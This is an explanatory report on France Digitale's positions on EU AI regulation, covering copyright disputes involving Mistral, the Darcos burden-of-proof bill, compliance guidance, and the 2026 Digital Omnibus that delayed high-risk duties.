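About 80 cultural organisations wrote to the French government in 2023 to object to its position on copyright in the AI Act. Pascal Rogard, who headed the authors' society SACD, told Le Monde that for the first time France, the birthplace of copyright, had failed to defend it. When someone asked Macron about the draft Act's rigidity at the 2023 VivaTech trade fair, however, he began by saying that the priority was to accelerate, according to the law firm Kramer Levin.

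Mistral's main worry was secrecy. Mensch said in early 2024 that the Act should not force him to disclose business secrets. This is in tension with what authors want from the Act's summary of training content, because a summary detailed enough for a novelist to find her books in it may also reveal to a competitor how Mistral chose its data.

France Digitale supports the exception too. In its June 2026 contribution to the Commission's review of the copyright directive, it "strongly" backed keeping text and data mining for AI training and complained that the opt-out can significantly restrict startups' access to data. It argued partly on cultural grounds, warning that models trained without European material would leave Europeans dependent on technologies shaped by other people's perspectives. The published summary calls for a balance with creators but proposes no replacement for the opt-out.

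In December 2024, after a study of AI and copyright, France Digitale had proposed something more concrete, a special contribution that AI producers would pay into a fund for rightholders. Noël described it to the inquiry as one possible solution among others. Mistral would have to pay such a levy, but a startup that only used its models would not pay it directly. This is the clearest case of France Digitale suggesting something that would cost Mistral money. The levy might still benefit Mistral, since a predictable payment is easier to plan for than lawsuits from thousands of authors. That would depend largely on the rate and on whether paying gave a developer any legal protection, neither of which Noël specified.

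In April 2026 France Digitale came out against a Senate bill by Laure Darcos that would reverse the burden of proof. Currently, an author who sues has to show that a developer used the work, which is difficult without seeing the training data. Noël said the bill would make companies that supply or use AI models prove that they had not used protected works. France Digitale's members that make AI and those that use it therefore had the same reason to oppose the bill.

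Noël raised two objections to the bill at the inquiry, according to the Assemblée nationale record. One was that it would cause many lawsuits, because it is very hard to prove that something is missing from an enormous body of data. Her main objection was that the bill covered only France, so developers would move elsewhere and avoid French works, which could make French culture less visible in their models. She asked what the point was of putting public money into "a Mistral AI" if France then prevented it from developing there.

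Chatelain countered by citing an investigation by the news site Mediapart, which she said had found that Mistral copied entire copyrighted books. She asked what use a French model was if it copied an American one that ignored French law. Noël replied that a visitor's photograph in a museum may show a protected painting in the background and end up in a training set by accident. This explains why some protected material is hard to avoid, but not how whole books would get in.

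Noël also pointed out that rightholders can opt out of having their works collected. Two months later, France Digitale told the Commission that this opt-out too often hindered startups. The two statements are compatible if France Digitale wants a narrower opt-out and payment for authors, but it would help if the group clarified this.

Philippe Latombe, the inquiry's chair, asked whether Noël wanted to abandon copyright altogether. She said she did not, and that protecting rightholders was a priority. He also asked whether the bill would hinder French companies more than American ones such as the maker of Grok. Noël asked in reply what would stop foreign companies from using French data if French companies could not. She did not explain why a French court could not apply the same burden of proof to a foreign company that sells its model in France. Her argument is stronger as a case for EU-level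 action, which she asked for, because a single rule would give developers less reason to move between member states.

Mensch appeared before the same inquiry less than a month later and did not mention the Darcos bill. He complained more generally that data protection law, copyright law and the AI Act all cover data from the internet but that their rules differ slightly. The government's position on the AI Act in 2023 also does not reliably show its view of this bill, which concerns evidence in French lawsuits. The Senate had adopted the bill by the time Noël testified, but it still needed the approval of the National Assembly, where Chatelain and Latombe sit.

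## What has France Digitale asked for since the Act became law?

Since the Act became law, France Digitale has mainly asked for clearer guidance, more time and lighter duties for small companies. Its most detailed requests are in a paper of 26 March 2026 on the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendment that delayed and simplified parts of the Act. Most of these requests were already in a text the EU institutions were negotiating.

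### Helping companies comply

In February 2024, before the Act was final, France Digitale published its free compliance guide with Wavestone and Gide. The three organisations advised companies to list every AI system they use, because the duties apply to each system separately, and then to sort the systems by risk. For high-risk systems they set out ten steps, from risk management and data quality to registration in an EU database and the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules.

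The guide applies these steps to TechInnovate, a fictional company that wants to sell software for pre-selecting job applicants. Its project costs about €60,000 and needs three data scientists, experts in recruitment and data protection, a project manager for a month and a lawyer for two days. TechInnovate tests the software for bias in a regulatory sandbox, documents it, obtains the CE mark and uses it to reassure customers.

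This budget looks optimistic, since most startups that gave an estimate in the 2022 survey expected compliance alone to cost far more, though the budget is for an invented company and isn't evidence of real costs. The guide warns of "significant legal uncertainty" in the procedure for showing that a system is not high-risk. It also wrongly lists deepfakes among the banned uses in one table, then correctly explains a page later that an artistic deepfake only needs a label. A consultancy and a law firm made that mistake, so a small startup could easily make it too.

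Marianne Tordeux Bitker, then France Digitale's director of public affairs, called the vote on the Act "bitter-sweet" in *AI Act compliance*, the association's announcement of the guide. She accepted that the law responded to a major challenge in transparency and ethics, but feared it would create barriers that benefit American and Chinese competitors. Those competitors have the same duties when they sell in Europe, so Mensch's version of the argument is stronger, that compliance is a greater burden for small companies.

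In 2024, France Digitale also published *From chips to apps*, a study of Europe's prospects in generative AI, for which it consulted 40 prominent startups and investors. Because the group was small and chosen for its prominence, the study can show what worries successful companies but not how common those worries are.

### Doubts about standards and sandboxes

Agata Hidalgo, who worked on public affairs at France Digitale, assessed the Act in more detail at a round table published as LJA Magazine's *IA Act* (2024). She called the result mixed after three years of work in Paris and Brussels. She welcomed the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, but disliked the rules for general-purpose models. She thought that a threshold based on computing power would not last, and that companies had no legal certainty because the Commission could add other criteria later. These two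 complaints are in tension, because the Commission could use the same power to replace an outdated threshold.

Hidalgo's concerns about technical standards probably affect more of the association's members. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards largely determine what compliance means in practice. Hidalgo said that health companies were used to CE marking, but companies selling legal or recruitment software often were not. Certification could also take up one or more full-time employees.

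Hidalgo also asked whether standards written mostly by large companies would reflect what startups can manage. France Digitale had an employee involved for two years with Afnor, the French standards body, and its European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC. Most small companies could not imagine sparing someone for that. Hidalgo said Microsoft and Huawei were the best represented. She gave no attendance figures, but the imbalance is plausible because participation takes so much time.

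Hidalgo also had doubts about sandboxes, even though France Digitale had requested them in 2023. She said they were wonderful on paper, but she questioned what a sandbox would add when the Act already exempts research and development. Lawmakers had refused the presumption of conformity that would have given sandboxes a clear benefit, and France Digitale was now discussing with the finance ministry what legal support a French sandbox could offer instead.

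### The code of practice and the 2025 pause campaign

France Digitale took part in the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme started by Thierry Breton in which companies and associations share ways of complying with the Act. Its position on the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, is much less clear. France Digitale did not mention the code in its October 2025 submission to the Commission or in its March 2026 paper. Both documents deal mostly with companies that build or use AI systems, although the central dispute in 2023 had been over duties for models.

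Also in July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to pause key parts of the Act for two years. Startup founders and investors made a similar appeal that summer. France Digitale has not been confirmed as a signatory of either letter, and Mistral's signature does not commit the association. The October submission does not ask for a pause.

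### The October 2025 submission

The Commission had invited comments on a package it was preparing to simplify the EU's digital laws. France Digitale's *Digital Package and Omnibus* (2025), sent on 14 October, complained that harmonised standards were unfinished and national authorities were not fully in place, although high-risk duties would apply from August 2026. It asked for practical guidance, standard assessment templates, and publication of the standards "well ahead of the application date". The Commission could have met the last request by speeding up the standards or by moving the date.

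Several of the association's other complaints were about the overlap between the AI Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). France Digitale asked how startups could lawfully train AI on personal data. It also asked how they should reconcile the AI Act's duty to prevent bias with the GDPR's requirement to collect as little data as possible. For example, a developer may need to know applicants' ethnicity to check whether recruitment software rejects people from an ethnic minority more often, but ethnicity is among the data the GDPR protects most strictly.

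France Digitale also objected to duplicate impact assessments. The GDPR requires one before risky uses of personal data, and the AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The association called the two "uncoordinated". A common template would save work, but the criticism is somewhat overstated, because Article 27 of the AI Act lets the second assessment build on the first. The AI Act requirement also applies mainly to public bodies, providers of public services, banks and insurers. Many startups would therefore deal with it only when answering their customers' questions.

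The longest part of the submission is about a different law, the Data Act. Startups that sell software by subscription rely on multi-year contracts, and France Digitale feared that new rights to switch supplier would let customers leave early. It asked the Commission a long list of questions about termination and penalties.

France Digitale warned that simplifying digital laws must not weaken the Digital Services Act or the Digital Markets Act, the platform laws it had campaigned for. Some companies, by contrast, wanted lighter rules in all digital laws.

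### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025, five weeks after the submission, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council adopted its mandate on 13 March 2026 and Parliament adopted its position on 26 March, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026). France Digitale's paper is also dated 26 March, too late to shape either position. The association aimed it at the trilogues, listing what negotiators should preserve and what they should clarify.

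France Digitale called the proposal "generally beneficial" to startups and scaleups, but opposed how the Commission wanted to set the new deadlines. As CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains, the deadlines would depend on when the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available. High-risk duties would apply six months after that confirmation for Annex III systems, such as recruitment software, and twelve months after it for systems in Annex I products, such as medical devices. If the confirmation never came, the duties would apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

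France Digitale asked for those two final dates to become the fixed start dates. A startup could then plan its hiring and product launches without waiting for a Commission decision that might leave it six months to comply. The association also wanted the Commission to publish its guidelines at least six months before the duties began, if possible. However, fixed dates have the drawback that the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. Fixed dates also rule out an earlier start if the standards are ready early, so France Digitale was asking for the longest delay the Commission had offered as well as for certainty.

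The Council and Parliament had also chosen these fixed dates in their negotiating positions, and the final law includes them. Annex III duties therefore start 16 months later than planned, and Annex I duties 12 months later.

### The case against the delay

Civil society groups, including European Digital Rights, opposed the delay because it leaves people without the Act's protections for longer. Someone refused a job or a loan before 2027 is not helped if the software is properly tested only then. Delay can also reward companies and governments that were slow to prepare, and encourage them to expect another delay.

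The rules for existing products strengthen this objection. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Annex III systems on the market before 2 December 2027 must meet the requirements only if they are substantially modified afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A recruitment tool sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore avoid the requirements for years. The original Act had a similar rule, but the delay gives companies 16 more months to use it.

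Lawmakers responded, in the recitals of the final amendment, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that delays in finishing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They added that the changes were not meant to reduce protection. The delays are a good reason not to enforce detailed duties before companies can find out how to meet them. They are a weaker reason to postpone all the high-risk requirements together, because a company can keep records and arrange human oversight without a finished European standard.

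### Bias, sandboxes and paperwork

The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. The Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI developers and to companies that use AI. France Digitale supported the extension and opposed the Council's attempt to narrow it, arguing that startups needed flexibility and that the Commission's safeguards were sufficient.

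The final law extends the permission but allows developers to process sensitive data only where strictly necessary. A developer must first consider whether synthetic or less sensitive data would do. If it uses sensitive data, it must protect the data, restrict access to it and delete it in time. France Digitale feared that rigid rules would prevent startups from correcting bias effectively. The rules will certainly add work, but a developer that cannot find bias without ethnicity data should be able to show that it needs the data. The necessity test also protects the people whose data the developer uses, who may gain nothing from the product.

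France Digitale asked for startups, scaleups and innovative companies to get free and priority access to regulatory sandboxes. The 2024 Act already gave this to startups and other small companies, so the request mattered mostly for larger ones. The amendment extends priority access to "small mid-caps", which Orrick describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Many scaleups would qualify, but Mistral, with about 1,000 employees, would not.

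France Digitale also wanted EU-level sandboxes, so that companies would not face 27 different schemes. The Commission had already proposed letting its AI Office run one, though only for certain systems.

France Digitale supported several cuts to paperwork, including the removal of registration duties for what it called "certain high risk AI systems". But the provision it cited, Article 6(4), covers Annex III systems that their developers have judged not to be high-risk. Registration takes a company little time, and the public database is one of the few ways outsiders can learn that a developer has exempted itself. Neither Orrick nor White & Case, another law firm, lists the removal of this duty among the amendment's main changes, which suggests that the proposal was dropped during the negotiations.

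The association also welcomed the proposal to remove companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand the AI they work with (AI literacy), noting that both the Commission and the member states backed the change. The final law instead weakened the duty. Companies must now take measures to support AI literacy but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

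France Digitale did support one new restriction, a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It cited the Council's mandate as the source. The final ban covers both apps designed for this purpose and general image generators that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Startups that make image generators therefore have to invest in filters and in handling reports of misuse.

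The table shows where each main request stood when France Digitale's paper appeared and what happened to it.

| Request of 26 March 2026 | Already in a negotiating text? | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Yes, in the Council's and Parliament's positions; the Commission had them as latest limits | Adopted |
| Wider use of sensitive data against bias, without the Council's limits | Yes, in the Commission's proposal | Wider use adopted, but only where strictly necessary |
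| Free and priority sandbox access, including for scaleups | Partly; the 2024 Act already covered small companies | Priority access extended to small mid-caps |
| Simpler documentation and quality rules for small mid-caps | Yes, in the Commission's proposal | Adopted |
| No registration of self-exempted systems | Yes, in the Commission's proposal | Apparently rejected |
| No AI literacy duty for companies | Yes, backed by the Commission and the Council | Duty softened but kept |
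| Ban on non-consensual sexual imagery | Yes, in the Council's mandate | Adopted |

### What has happened since

Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* reports that the Council approved it on 29 June. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

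Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission also published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk at about the same time. That was more than 16 months before the new Annex III deadline, so if the final version follows soon, France Digitale will have the six months' notice it asked for, at least on classification. But many of the technical standards were still in development, according to White & Case's account of the new law.

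The ban on non-consensual sexual imagery began to apply on 2 December 2026. The grace period for marking output as artificial ended the same day for generative AI systems already on the market before August.

The AI amendment leaves much of France Digitale's October 2025 list unresolved. The list's questions about training AI on personal data and about subscription contracts concern the GDPR and the Data Act, which the Commission proposed to change in a separate part of the package. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating that part when the AI amendment took effect, and France Digitale met David Cormand about it in May 2026.
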